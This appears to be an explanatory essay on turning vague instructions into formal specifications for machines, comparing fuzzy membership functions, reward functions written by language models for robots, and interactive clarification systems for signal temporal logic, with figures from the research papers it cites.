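Hedges such as "very" modify the curve of the word they go with. The usual definition of "very" squares the degree. If "much" does the same to "too hot", afternoon A was much too hot to degree 0.25 and afternoon B to degree 0.13. This definition gives an odd result at 30 °C, where a room that has only just become fully too hot is already fully *much* too hot, because the square of 1 is 1.

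*An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (Mamdani and Assilian, 1999; first published in 1975) applied these ideas to a small steam engine. A human operator stated rules of thumb for running the engine, and fuzzy logic converted them into an automatic controller. The researchers had set out to study how people could interact with a learning controller. Their controller had made no progress learning from nothing by the time the engine ran out of water, so they gave it the verbal rules as a starting point, and the rules alone worked "far better than expected".

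One step of a very small fuzzy controller for the room on afternoon A goes like this:

1. The thermometer reads 27.0 °C. The room is too hot to degree 0.50 and not too hot to degree 0.50.
2. The controller has two rules: "if the room is too hot, cool at 100% power" and "if the room is not too hot, cool at 20% power". Each applies as strongly as its condition is true, so both apply at 0.50.
3. The controller multiplies each power level by the strength of its rule and adds the results: 0.50 × 100 + 0.50 × 20 = 60.
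4. It divides by the sum of the strengths, here 1, and sets the cooling to 60%.

Engineers call the conversion back to a single number defuzzification. This simple version, in which every rule ends in a number, follows a design by Takagi and Sugeno. In Mamdani's design, the rules end in words such as "high", each with its own curve, and the controller typically takes the centre of the combined area as its output.

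At 26.2 °C the same rules give 49% cooling. Between 26.0 and 26.1 °C the cooling rises from 46.7% to 48.0%, so a small difference in temperature produces a small difference in cooling.

Most controllers have rules with more than one condition, such as "if the room is too hot *and* electricity is cheap, cool at 100% power". As with robustness, the standard "and" takes the smaller value and "or" the larger. If electricity is cheap to degree 0.30, this rule applies at 0.30 on both afternoons, and the difference between 27.0 and 26.2 °C has no effect. A designer who wants the difference to matter can multiply the degrees instead, which gives 0.15 for A and 0.11 for B. Somebody has to choose between these definitions, because the word "and" in the instruction is compatible with both.

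In the 1980s fuzzy control became a large industry, especially in Japan. Scientific American's *What is 'fuzzy logic'?* mentions its use in vacuum cleaners, microwave ovens and video cameras, and adds that many AI researchers doubted the reasoning behind these products. *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, 1994) reports that Honda's brochures for the 1994 Accord called the fuzzy controller in its automatic transmission "grade logic". Ronald Yager, a fuzzy-logic researcher who replied to Elkan, thought Honda avoided the word "fuzzy" because it doesn't help sell cars.

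### Instructions that already contain a number

Putting a number in an instruction does not make its boundary sharp. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Light over Heavy*, examined 212 software performance requirements, mostly from student projects. Of these, 35 had no target number, as in "the system shall be fast", 130 had one, and 47 had two. Splitting the 47 in two gave 259 requirements, and Wang and Chen judged all of them imprecise. In 108 it was unclear how far a result could fall short of the target, in 126 how much anyone would value a result better than the target, and in 35 what would be good enough. Some requirements had more than one of these gaps.

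Two of their examples differ by only a few words:

- "The search shall return in 15 seconds."
- "The search shall take no longer than 15 seconds."

Wang and Chen, who consulted earlier research and industry partners, read the first as a target with some tolerance, so anything up to 15 seconds is equally good and a slightly slower search may be acceptable. They read the second as a strict limit, under which a faster search may still be better.

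Their system, LQPR, converts such sentences into satisfaction curves, which are membership functions for "satisfactory". It assembles each curve from pieces that are flat, rising or falling. The far end of a falling piece often has to come from outside the sentence. In one of the paper's examples, a timeout of 10 seconds supplies it. If the search has a timeout of 60 seconds, the paper's rules give roughly these values:

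| Search time | "in 15 seconds" | "no longer than 15 seconds" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1 | 0.67 |
| 14 s | 1 | 0.07 |
| 16 s | 0.98 | 0 |
| 30 s | 0.67 | 0 |

The left-hand column is a plausible reading of a loose target. The right-hand column is less convincing, because a 14-second search meets the requirement but scores almost zero. The straight-line decline to zero comes from the method rather than from any customer's request.

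LQPR chooses the shape of a curve by comparing the sentence with a stock of phrases such as "at most", "more than" and "every", which the researchers labelled by hand. They tested it on requirements that they had not used to build the stock. Its average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed labels, was 0.853. BERT, an older language model that they trained on the same examples, scored 0.830. Three general chat models, Gemma-27B, Deepseek-67B and Llama-8B, scored about 0.59 with ten worked examples in the prompt.

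These three models were small even when the paper came out, so the result is weak evidence of what the best current models can do. The "correct" answers were also the researchers' own readings of the requirements. For example, one requirement is that a server synchronise with its backup every 2 hours. The researchers labelled a shorter interval as worse than 2 hours, but the chat models treated it as equally good, and plenty of server owners might agree with the models.

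LQPR also cannot supply a target that the instruction leaves out. "Don't let the room get too hot", like "the system shall be fast", contains no number, so the most LQPR could do is draw a straight line between two temperatures that somebody else provides.

### Two numbers in place of one

A threshold requires one number, but the curve for "too hot" requires two, 24 and 30 °C, and a choice of shape between them. Someone else might start the curve at 25 °C and end it at 28 °C, in which case afternoon A would peak at 0.67 and B at 0.40. The curve also has sharp boundaries where it starts and ends. At 24.0 °C the room is not too hot at all, and at 24.1 °C it is too hot to a small degree, although nobody can feel that difference either. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness because the edge of the borderline region is itself blurred.

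Some supporters of fuzzy logic also worry about false precision. In his reply to Elkan, Christian Freksa writes that numerical grades are hardly justified for concepts in people's minds, and suggests an ordering may suit them better. People might agree that 27.0 °C is a clearer case of "too hot" than 26.2 °C without being able to say by how much. Burhan Türkşen, another contributor to the debate, argues that statements that join vague words with "and" or "or" should each get a range of grades instead of a single one.

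The practical defence is that errors in a curve do less damage than errors in a threshold. If a threshold moves from 26.0 to 26.5 °C, afternoon B changes from a failure to a pass. If both ends of the curve move up by half a degree, the cooling at the peak of B falls from 49% to 43%, and the occupant may not notice. This is an advantage for a machine that runs every day and can be adjusted.

But adjustment weakens the link with the original words. Elkan observes that in the fuzzy controllers companies deploy, engineers or learning algorithms tune the numbers until the machine performs well. If the room is more comfortable with a curve from 25 to 31 °C, the engineer will use that curve, whatever the owner would call "too hot". The tuned curve may serve the owner's intent better than a faithful translation would, but it no longer measures what the owner's words meant.

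### When the system has to act

A variable-speed compressor can run at 49% power, so the controller never has to decide whether the room is too hot. Many other actions have no middle setting. If the owner also wants a text message when the room gets too hot, the system either sends it or doesn't, so somebody has to choose the degree of "too hot" that triggers it. If the owner will tolerate a degree of up to one third, the condition for not sending a message is (x − 24) / 6 ≤ 1/3, which simplifies to x ≤ 26, the old threshold.

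This happens with any rising curve and any cut-off if only temperature counts. Degrees become more useful when several conditions can compensate for each other. Multiplying each afternoon's peak degree by its length in minutes gives 4.0 for A and 5.5 for B, so B was worse by this measure. An owner who sets the cut-off at 5 gets a message only on afternoon B. This rule lets mild heat count if it lasts long enough, which a plain temperature limit cannot do. The rule still switches abruptly at 5, and someone still had to choose how to weigh heat against time.

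The robustness of an STL formula is also graded, but it measures the distance from a threshold that somebody has already chosen. A membership function is meant to make that choice unnecessary, but it does so only when the action itself can be gradual.

### Too hot and not too hot

The philosopher Kit Fine, in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), argued against the idea that the degrees of truth of simple statements determine the degree of a compound one. His example is a blob whose colour is on the border between pink and red. "It is pink" and "it is red" are both borderline. "It is pink and it is red" is false, because the two colours exclude each other, but "it is red and it is red" is as borderline as "it is red". If both simple statements have the degree 0.5, a rule for "and" would have to return 0 in one case and 0.5 in the other from the same two inputs, which no function can do.

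The same thing can happen with two bedrooms. Suppose the front one is at 27.0 °C, the back one is at 26.2 °C, and the same standard applies to both. "The back bedroom is too hot and the front one isn't" should be false wherever anyone draws the line, because the front bedroom is hotter. But the standard rule for "and" gives it a value of 0.37, the smaller of 0.37 for "the back bedroom is too hot" and 0.50 for "the front one isn't". A controller instructed to send all the cold air to the back when this statement is true would partly follow that instruction, even though it should not apply.

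One alternative definition of "and" repairs this case by adding the two degrees, subtracting 1 and replacing a negative result with 0. It correctly gives the bedroom statement the degree 0, but it also gives 0 to "the front bedroom is too hot and the front bedroom is too hot", which should be 0.50. In their reply to Elkan, George Klir and Bo Yuan write that fuzzy systems that keep the law of contradiction have to give up other familiar laws, including the one that makes "A and A" equivalent to "A".

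Fine's own proposal keeps the connection between the two rooms without using degrees of truth. It counts a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise, and false if it is false on every one. Every threshold between 24 and 30 °C makes the bedroom statement false, so it counts as false, even though neither room is clearly too hot.

One example of this kind doesn't work against fuzzy logic, because it involves ignorance rather than partial truth. Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel imagine that John Doe's plane has crashed somewhere remote. If "he is alive" gets 0.5, then so do "he is dead" and "he is both dead and alive". But he is definitely either dead or alive. Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets, in their own reply to Elkan, insist on distinguishing ignorance from partial truth and assign such cases to a separate theory of uncertainty.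 They also find it natural that "tall and not tall" is partly true of a man of 1.75 m. People do say "it is and it isn't" about borderline cases, so that answer has some force for a single room, but it doesn't help with the two bedrooms, where both temperatures are known and one is higher.

### The dispute over Elkan's paradox

Elkan, a computer scientist, asked how fuzzy logic could be so successful in products when critics were attacking its foundations. His article appeared with fifteen replies, several of them angry.

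Elkan's mathematical argument concerns two ways of writing "if A, then B" that ordinary logic treats as equivalent: "not (A and not B)" and "B, or else neither A nor B". Suppose A is "the back bedroom is too hot", with degree 0.37, and B is "the front bedroom is too hot", with degree 0.50. The standard fuzzy rules give the first version a degree of 0.63 and the second 0.50. Elkan proved that if the two versions must always have the same degree, then any two statements have either equal degrees or degrees that add up to 1. Only two truth values are then possible, so fuzzy logic reduces to ordinary logic.

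Zadeh, Yager and Enrique Ruspini gave essentially the same answer. The equivalence depends on the law that every statement of the form "B or not B" is fully true, which fuzzy logic deliberately rejects. For a room at 27.0 °C, "too hot or not too hot" is true only to degree 0.50. Ruspini concluded that Elkan had shown only that fuzzy logic and classical logic are different systems. *On Elkan's theorems* (Bělohlávek and Klir, 2007) later gave simpler proofs to clarify what the theorem means.

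The replies seem right that there is no contradiction, but Elkan's answer still matters to anyone who writes specifications. He pointed out that an engineer simplifying a set of rules could easily use the equivalence without noticing. This is harmless in ordinary logic, but simplifying fuzzy rules this way can change how the machine behaves.

Elkan also claimed that fuzzy controllers work well for reasons unrelated to fuzzy logic. They usually have fewer than 100 rules, often fewer than 20. The rules go straight from sensor readings to settings, with no long chains of reasoning in which errors could build up, and engineers tune the numbers. Elkan thought that other rule systems with adjustable numbers would work as well. The room controller supports his view. Its two rules amount to the formula "cooling = 20 + 13.3 × (x − 24)" between 24 and 30 °C. A conventional proportional controller,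 which raises its output in proportion to the error, can produce the same straight line without using degrees of truth.

Hamid Berenji and Yager replied that fuzzy sets are why so few rules are enough. Each rule covers a broad range of temperatures, and the overlap between rules fills in the intermediate values. Elkan accepted that this blending is useful but doubted it would scale to larger problems, because the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With five words per input, two inputs have 25 combinations and six have 15,625.

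His opponents conceded much of his main point. Klir and Yuan wrote that most simple fuzzy controllers on the market were not explicitly based on fuzzy logic. Zadeh said that fuzzy logic in the narrow sense, the system for reasoning with degrees of truth, plays a very minor role in control. He distinguished it from the broad theory of classes with unsharp boundaries. Mamdani added that a successful product does not prove the theory that inspired it, just as working computer circuits do not prove that Boole was right about the laws of thought.

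If a fuzzy controller keeps a room comfortable, that is good evidence for smooth control and careful tuning, but weak evidence that "too hot" comes in degrees. Serchuk rejects the paradox in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, but leaves supporters of fuzzy logic to show why it is the right model of vagueness.

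## The view that the instruction should become a reward to optimise

A threshold or a membership curve can describe heat, but someone who says "don't let the room get too hot" usually also cares about the electricity bill and the compressor's noise, and would accept a little heat to reduce either. People who favour reward functions think most everyday instructions involve trade-offs like this, such as keeping a safe distance while arriving on time, or responding quickly but also well. A machine can't balance two goals if its specification mentions only one of them.

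An optimiser is a program that searches for the behaviour with the highest score under a reward function. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed, so the optimiser looks for the lowest score. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots that take instructions in ordinary language, gives the example "Pick up the apple, but stay away from the vase". The cost function puts a high penalty on any path near the vase. A planner then finds the path with the lowest total cost, which goes around the vase to the apple, without anyone having to describe it.

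This also suits the way people give instructions. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* that people tend to describe outcomes, such as a robot standing up, rather than details such as the torque on its hip motor. Likewise, the person in the warm room asks for a result and leaves the compressor speed to the machine.

### A weighted sum of penalties

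Yu and colleagues write the reward in a general form that covers most examples in this literature:

R = −[w₁·n₁(r₁) + w₂·n₂(r₂) + …]

Each r is the gap between a measured quantity and its target, such as a robot's current height minus the height it should reach. The function n turns the gap into a penalty, for example its absolute value or its square, so that a gap of zero has no penalty. The weight w sets how much that penalty counts relative to the others. The controller chooses the actions that maximise the total of R over a period of time.

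The heat term should count only the degrees above 26 °C, because the absolute difference from 26 °C would penalise 24 °C as much as 28 °C. Yu and colleagues used a similar one-sided term when they moved from simulation to a real robot arm. The optimiser had found movements that were too violent for the hardware, so they added a penalty on the arm's speed that applies only above a limit.

Multiplying the degrees above 26 °C by the minutes they last gives a score in degree-minutes. This score ranks the two afternoons in the opposite order from the formula that allows ten minutes above the limit:

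| | Degree-minutes above 26 °C | "Back to 26 °C within 10 minutes" |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon A (27.0 °C for 8 minutes) | 8 | passes |
| Afternoon B (26.2 °C for 15 minutes) | 3 | fails |

Many people would probably agree that A was worse, since B was barely above the limit. But the ranking depends on choices the instruction doesn't settle. If the penalty starts at 25 °C, A scores 16 and B scores 18, so B is worse again. If it starts at 26 °C but squares the excess before multiplying by the time, A scores 8 and B scores 0.6, so A is worse.

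So the reward function still contains a threshold, the temperature at which the penalty starts. As with a membership curve, a small error in this threshold matters less than it would in a formula, because ten minutes at 26.1 °C adds only one degree-minute to the penalty.

### A limit with a price

Once heat and money are in the same sum, the controller can trade one for the other. Suppose the penalty is €0.30 for each degree-hour above 26 °C. On a hot afternoon the room would settle at 27 °C, and holding it at 26 °C takes an extra 0.8 kWh an hour.

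| Price of electricity | Extra cooling for an hour | Penalty for an hour at 27 °C | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.30 per kWh | €0.24 | €0.30 | cools to 26 °C |
| €0.40 per kWh | €0.32 | €0.30 | lets the room stay at 27 °C |

The owner's instruction is the same in both rows, but a ten-cent rise in the tariff has made the room a degree warmer. The change happens at €0.375 per kWh. Some owners would be happy with this, because they would turn the cooling down themselves if they saw the price, but a parent with a baby in the room would not be.

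The shape of the penalty matters as much as its weight. If the penalty is €0.30 an hour for each degree above 26 °C, and each further degree of cooling also takes 0.8 kWh an hour, then at €0.40 per kWh the controller saves two cents an hour for each degree it doesn't remove. It therefore does none of the extra cooling, even if the room would reach 32 °C. Squaring the excess prevents this, because each additional degree then adds a larger penalty than the last. With a penalty of €0.30 times the square of the excess, the controller cools until a little more cooling would cost as much as it saves. That leaves the room 0.40 °C over the limit at €0.30 per kWh and 0.53 °C over at €0.40.

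With a hard constraint, by contrast, a controller that must keep the room at or below 26 °C spends €0.32 for the hour, and would spend €32 if electricity cost a hundred times as much. But on a day when the air conditioner can't hold 26 °C even at full power, no plan satisfies the constraint, so the controller needs a separate rule for what to do next. A reward function still ranks 27 °C above 29 °C. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) lists the ability to relax constraints into penalties as an advantage of weighted sums. This is an advantage for a living room, but a defect for a cupboard of medicine with a limit of 25 °C on the label, where the price of electricity should make no difference.

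Designers can combine the two, for instance with a penalty that starts at 26 °C and a hard limit at 28 °C. They can also build a prohibition into the structure of the reward. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses reward machines, which are diagrams of the stages of a task with a reward for moving from one stage to another. Breaking a rule like "never pick up a box" can lead to a stage that ends the attempt, so nobody has to set a numerical trade-off between boxes and green balls. A language model wrote these machines from instructions and matched the reference in 114 of 120 runs.

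This is still not a guarantee, because the robot has to learn to follow the reward machine and may not learn it well. In one simulated 3D world, the robot was trained on a fixed set of recordings to pick up a red, a blue and a green ball in that order and never a box. Even with an expert-written reward machine, it succeeded in only 56% of attempts. The approach also works best when a camera image clearly shows whether a condition holds. An image can show whether the robot is holding a box, but "too hot" would first need its own definition.

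### Weights as exchange rates

A weight of €0.30 per degree-hour is an exchange rate between heat and money. Adding a third term creates further rates that nobody may have checked. If an hour of loud fan noise carries a penalty of €0.05, it counts the same as 10 degree-minutes of heat. Afternoon A, with 8 degree-minutes, carries a penalty of €0.04, so the controller would allow the whole excursion to avoid an hour of loud fan noise. The owner may disagree with that trade, but would have to divide the noise penalty by the heat weight to notice it.

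Only the ratios between the weights affect the result. As Shi and Knox point out, doubling all the weights doubles every score and leaves the best behaviour unchanged. It therefore makes little sense to ask a person how important heat is without comparing it with something else.

Shi and Knox propose a procedure for building such a reward from a task described in words. The designer asks why each stated goal matters until the answers reach basic aims. For a car journey, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", "avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost", and "drive safely" becomes "minimise collisions". The designer then picks measurable quantities for these aims and removes duplicates, since penalising two measurements of the same delay would count it twice. Finally, a person answers "would you rather" questions that narrow down the weights. If they prefer an hour at 27 °C to paying another €0.40,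 for example, their weight on heat is below €0.40 per degree-hour.

Turning aims into measurements can lose meaning before anyone chooses a weight. In Shi and Knox's example, trip duration in seconds closely matches time, but for collisions they use the car's peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly its acceleration changes). These are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the person cares about. A car that brakes hard to miss a cyclist could score worse on this measure than one that clips the cyclist at a steady speed. Shi and Knox recommend several different proxies, so that a machine can't easily do well on all of them without doing what people wanted.

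### Language models that write rewards

Writing rewards by hand is slow, and even experts do it badly. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal. A bad reward can waste a long training run, because the program learns to repeat whatever earns a high score.

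Language to Rewards, the system that Yu and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, was an early attempt to hand this work to a language model. For the instruction "Spin fast", given to a simulated four-legged robot, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4 fills in a template that describes the robot's motion. The template has blanks for the height and tilt of the body, the turning speed in degrees per second and so on.
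2. GPT-4 converts this description into short pieces of code that set the targets in the reward function.
3. An optimiser plans a sequence of movements with a high total reward, using a simulation of the robot. The robot carries out the start of the plan, and the optimiser makes a new plan from wherever the robot is now. Engineers call this model predictive control.

The template makes the model work out the movement before it writes code. Without it, the model often rewarded an open drawer but left out a reward for moving the hand to the handle.

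Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 tasks, nine with the four-legged robot and eight with a robot arm and hand. For each task, the model wrote ten rewards, and the researchers ran each one 50 times. The system reliably completed 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which GPT-4 could only combine ready-made skills such as walking and turning. People could also correct the robot as they watched, and four instructions were enough to make it stand up and moonwalk.

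The model chose the number for "fast". Its prompt includes the instruction to "just use your best judgement" if it is unsure of a value. The weights came mostly from the engineers, who chose defaults that gave the terms roughly equal size. The model could change the targets or switch a term off.

The results make it hard to tell whether the model's judgement was good. The success criterion for "Spin fast" was reaching "a fast turning speed", which leaves "fast" as vague as it was in the instruction. Other criteria were exact because the researchers had added numbers. An object to be lifted to 0.5 metres had to stay above 0.4 metres for one second, and a tap counted as on after a turn of 90 degrees. Yu and colleagues also mention "walk gracefully" as a difficult instruction for their system, whose template has blanks for height and speed but no obvious place for grace.

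### Searching for a better reward

Later systems let the model write the whole formula and then test it. In Eureka, GPT-4 reads the task description and the simulation's source code, then writes 16 candidate rewards. The system trains a robot with each one and measures how well the robot does the task. GPT-4 then receives the best reward with a summary of the training and writes 16 new versions. The process runs for five rounds in total. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

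The paper prints some of the code, including a reward for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a given position. The reward adds 0.5 times a score for the object's rotation to 0.3 times a score for keeping the fingertips close, and subtracts 0.2 times a penalty for spinning. These weights are easy to read and edit, which is an advantage over a neural network that outputs a score with no explanation. But the printed spinning penalty, which starts at a speed of 0.5, shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 to 0.007 at 1.5. Its name suggests it should grow, so anyone who checks such code has to read the formulas as well as the labels.

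Fixed weights became a known weakness of these systems. In their survey, Yao and colleagues explain that a poor first choice of terms and weights can stop a robot from learning at all, and they describe later methods that adjust the weights automatically.

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the search more efficient by arranging the rewards in a tree, where each branch is a series of revisions. The system picks a promising branch, and a language model changes a term, adjusts the weights, borrows from another good reward or tries something different. The system tested up to 80 rewards for each of seven tasks, and up to 512 for each of ten harder tasks with two robot hands.

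For the seven tasks, Gao and colleagues report scores on a scale where 1 is the level of the human experts:

| Language model | Eureka | Revolve (evolutionary search) | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.68 |

Much of the bottom row comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the experts' reward worked so badly that RF-Agent scores nearly 11. On the other six tasks, RF-Agent averages about 1.3 with GPT-4o and Eureka about 1.2. RF-Agent is still ahead, but its typical gain over a human expert is much smaller than you would expect from its average of 2.68 across all seven tasks. Both language models are about two years old, so a current model might need less searching.

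Even when the goal is clear, designers may have to search for a reward that works. In one task, a simulated ant should move forward as fast as possible. When Gao and colleagues used forward speed as the reward, the ant scored only 0.14, compared with 6.75 with the experts' reward and 7.10 with the best one from RF-Agent. An agent that can't yet walk receives almost no reward for speed, so designers add terms that reward intermediate progress, which is known as reward shaping.

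Shaping makes weights harder to interpret as what a person values. Some of Eureka's best rewards correlated negatively with the experts' rewards for the same task. *MLREF* (2026) prompts a language model to consider the relative importance of each term, but also to keep the weights balanced so that no term dominates. Balanced weights may help a robot learn, but the heat term should dominate for the parent of a sleeping baby.

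### What counted as success

Eureka and RF-Agent both need a score for the task before they start, such as the ant's speed. Their results are good evidence that a language model can find a reward that raises a known score, but much weaker evidence that it can work out the right score from a vague request, because somebody had already chosen the score.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the score may not match what people want, and they tested this with a simulated humanoid that had to run. One version learned from Eureka's best reward. The other learned from a reward that GPT-4 revised after a person watched the runner and described what it should do differently. Twenty people who didn't know the project compared videos of the two. A large majority preferred the runner that had learned from the comments, which was slower but had a safer and more stable gait, qualities that the instruction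 to run had left out.

Success can also be uncertain when people judge it directly. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write rewards for 17 tasks in which a robot handles objects, and on 13 of them the results were similar to or better than those from expert rewards. The researchers also tried six movements that had no expert reward and judged these from videos. For the instruction "lie down", they counted 98 of 100 attempts by a four-legged robot as successes. Yet they use the same instruction as an example of ambiguity, because the robot can lie either way up. When a researcher playing the user asked for the other position, GPT-4 wrote a new reward and the robot learned to do it. The robot lay down reliably in the original test, but a user who wanted it the other way up would have counted those attempts as failures.

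A vague instruction can cause more trouble if the model that writes the reward also defines success. In *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes both the reward and the completion conditions for each learned step of a task. This saves human work, but if the model misinterprets the instruction, the same mistake can appear in both. A second model reviews videos of the robot and suggests corrections, which gives the system another chance to catch the error.

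*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a robot does a task the way someone asked. The system keeps an existing reward for completing the task and adds separate terms for the user's stated preferences about which subtask to do next and how to do it. In a simulated kitchen, for example, the robot has to carry apples and eggs to a sink. The user wants it to alternate between them and to avoid a stool whenever it is fetching or delivering an egg. A single reward that depends only on the current situation can't express the alternation, because it has no record of what the robot carried last.

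GPT-4o wrote 24 candidate rewards of each type for each of three simulated settings. Qian and colleagues discarded those that failed to complete the task and checked how many of the rest followed the preferences perfectly:

| Setting | Single reward | Separate rewards for choosing and doing subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue: deliver one type of supply at a time, avoid hazards | 12.5% | 69% |
| Apples and eggs: alternate them, avoid the stool | 0% | 62.5% |
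| Salad: chop the ingredients in a set order | 10% | 93% |

Thirty people also watched videos from the rescue and salad settings and rated, from 1 to 5, how well the robot followed the preferences. In the rescue setting, the separate rewards averaged 4.64 overall, against 3.46 for the single reward. For the chopping order, they averaged 4.47, against 1.70.

This is good evidence that the form of a reward affects which wishes it can express. But most of the wishes were precise, such as tomatoes before onions. The vaguest was to avoid the stool, and the researchers set how close was too close in a reward they wrote by hand. A similar test for the room would have to compare the model's €0.30 per degree-hour with the price at which the person who gave the instruction would turn the cooling down.

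## The view that the person should supply the missing numbers

Only the person who gave a vague instruction can say what number they meant. Suppose two neighbours each tell a controller not to let the room get too hot. One starts to complain at 25 °C and the other at 27 °C. A translator given only this instruction can't distinguish between the neighbours, so any single threshold it writes will be wrong for at least one of them.

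A translator can choose better numbers if it has more information, such as how each neighbour used to set the old thermostat. But the neighbours chose those settings, so they are still supplying the number, even though no one asks them for it.

People who take this view therefore try to make it as easy as possible for the person to supply the numbers. A system can ask questions before it writes a formula, or write one first and describe it in plain language for the person to correct. It can also show the person pairs of outcomes and infer the numbers from the person's choices.

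### Asking before translating

Before it questions the user, ClarifySTL, the system by Fang and colleagues, looks for three kinds of missing information, which match the parts of an STL formula:

- Times, as when a requirement has "soon" where the formula needs a number of seconds.
- Numbers, as in "speed is high" instead of "speed exceeds 50".
- Conditions, as in "speed > 50, brake activates", which leaves out the "if".

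The conversation goes like this:

1. A small language model, trained for this job, decides whether the requirement has a gap and of which kind.
2. GPT-4o writes a question about the gap, and the user answers it.
3. GPT-4o adds the answer to the requirement, and the small model checks the new version. This repeats until it finds no more gaps.
4. Another detector looks for ambiguity, such as an "it" that could refer to either of two signals.
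5. If the requirement is ambiguous, GPT-4o writes several candidate formulas, restates each in English and asks the user about the points where they differ. This also repeats until the detector is satisfied.
6. A language model translates the finished sentence into STL.

The English restatements in step 5 greatly improve GPT-4o's questions. When it compared restatements, 95% of its questions identified the real ambiguity, up from 67% when it compared the candidate formulas directly.

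To train the detectors, Fang and colleagues had GPT-4o damage complete requirements, for instance by deleting a threshold or replacing it with "high". The detector for missing information then judged 91% of test sentences correctly, compared with 79% for three computer science students with basic training in STL and 68% for the best general language model. For ambiguity, the detector scored 93%, the students 72%, and the best general model 55%, only slightly better than chance. The general models saw only three examples each, while the detectors had trained on thousands of sentences with the same kinds of damage as the test sentences. The general models also date from 2024 and 2025, and a current one would probably do better.

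Ten people then answered the system's questions about defective requirements. The final formula was correct in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset and the defect. General models that ran the same conversation without the trained detectors were correct in 58% to 82%. On the full test sets, ClarifySTL's formulas matched 67% and 71% of the symbols in the reference formulas, about 14 points more than the earlier translator KGST.

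All ten participants were graduate students or researchers with at least three years' experience of STL, and they answered questions about benchmark requirements rather than their own rooms. When two of them clarified the same requirement, the resulting formulas matched 87% of the time. They were probably working from some shared source or convention, since people relying only on their own idea of a "high" speed would be unlikely to agree so often. The experiment is good evidence that the questions identify what is missing and that an informed person can supply it. It is much weaker evidence that someone who has never thought about what "too hot" means in degrees could do the same.

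The paper's worked example shows that a number can be misinterpreted even when the user supplies it. The user wanted signal x₂ to fall by 0.5 after a trigger, but the final formula requires x₂ to stay below 0.5, starting at time zero. The error probably began with the question "What specific value should signal x₂ decrease?", because the answer "0.5" could be either an amount or a level. The rewritten requirement, that x₂ "will decrease 0.5 for the next 30 seconds", is also ambiguous. It could mean 0.5 in total or 0.5 every second, but the detector accepted it as complete.

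A fall of 0.5 is also awkward to write in STL. A predicate depends only on the signals' values at one moment, so it can't compare x₂ with its value when the trigger occurred. An engineer would have to define an extra signal, such as the drop in x₂ over the previous 30 seconds, and put the threshold on that. The timing is easier to correct. The engineer can put an if-then statement inside an "always" operator, with the trigger as the "if" and the 30-second condition as the "then", so that the 30 seconds start at the trigger.

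ClarifySTL prompts the user only for information it needs to complete a formula. For the room, that would be a temperature and probably a time limit, but not which sensor to use, whether the rule applies when nobody is home, or how much the cooling may cost. Even so, requirements took an average of 3.7 rounds of clarification. That may be acceptable for an engineer specifying a gearbox, but someone leaving the house would probably not stay to finish.

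### Several readings, or none

A system can save the person some of this effort by listing the possible readings. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) does this for sentences such as "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." This could mean that the robot must avoid A only if it goes to C, or that it must avoid A in either case. A parser produces up to 40 parses of the sentence, fixed rules turn each one into a formula, and the system merges duplicates, which leaves two formulas. The user could then choose between them by looking at a sample path for each, without reading the formulas.

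Fushimi and colleagues tested their rules on 12 sentences and recovered every reading they had identified by hand, including all five readings of the most complicated sentence. When asked to list the readings of the five ambiguous sentences, ChatGPT found 11 of 14. The test was very small, and the rules cover only a narrow range of instructions about reaching and avoiding places.

The system also gives each reading a score from the grammar program, which doesn't account for what anyone is likely to want. Another instruction gives the robot 10 seconds to get to B and then 15 more to get to C, again "while avoiding A". The reading in which the robot avoids A only on the way from B to C gets 99%, and the one in which it avoids A throughout gets 1%. If A is an open stairwell, the owner almost certainly meant the second reading, which a system that showed only the top candidate would leave out.

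Listing the possible interpretations of an instruction can help resolve ambiguity, but it can't supply a missing number. Fushimi and colleagues assume that the sentence states its time limits. "Don't let the room get too hot" states none, and any maximum temperature from 24 to 30 °C would fit the same sentence structure.

Another way to save effort is to involve the person only when the translation looks doubtful. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter to an existing translator to check each formula for two signs of trouble. One is a poor match between the instruction and an English restatement of the formula. The other is that the translator gives different formulas for the same instruction. The filter averages the two into a suspicion score and withholds any formula whose score is above a cut-off.

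The cut-off is set by conformal risk control, which needs a set of instructions whose correct formulas are known. Suppose there are 199 of these, and the designer will tolerate wrong formulas getting through for 5% of instructions. If a cut-off lets k wrong formulas through, (k + 1)/200 must be at most 0.05, so k can be at most 9. The designer picks the most lenient cut-off that meets this limit. Wang and colleagues prove that the rate of wrong formulas getting through then stays at or below 5% on average, if new instructions are of the same kind as the 199.

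The 5% is a share of all instructions, including those the filter withholds. If the filter withholds half of them, up to 10% of the formulas that get through can be wrong.

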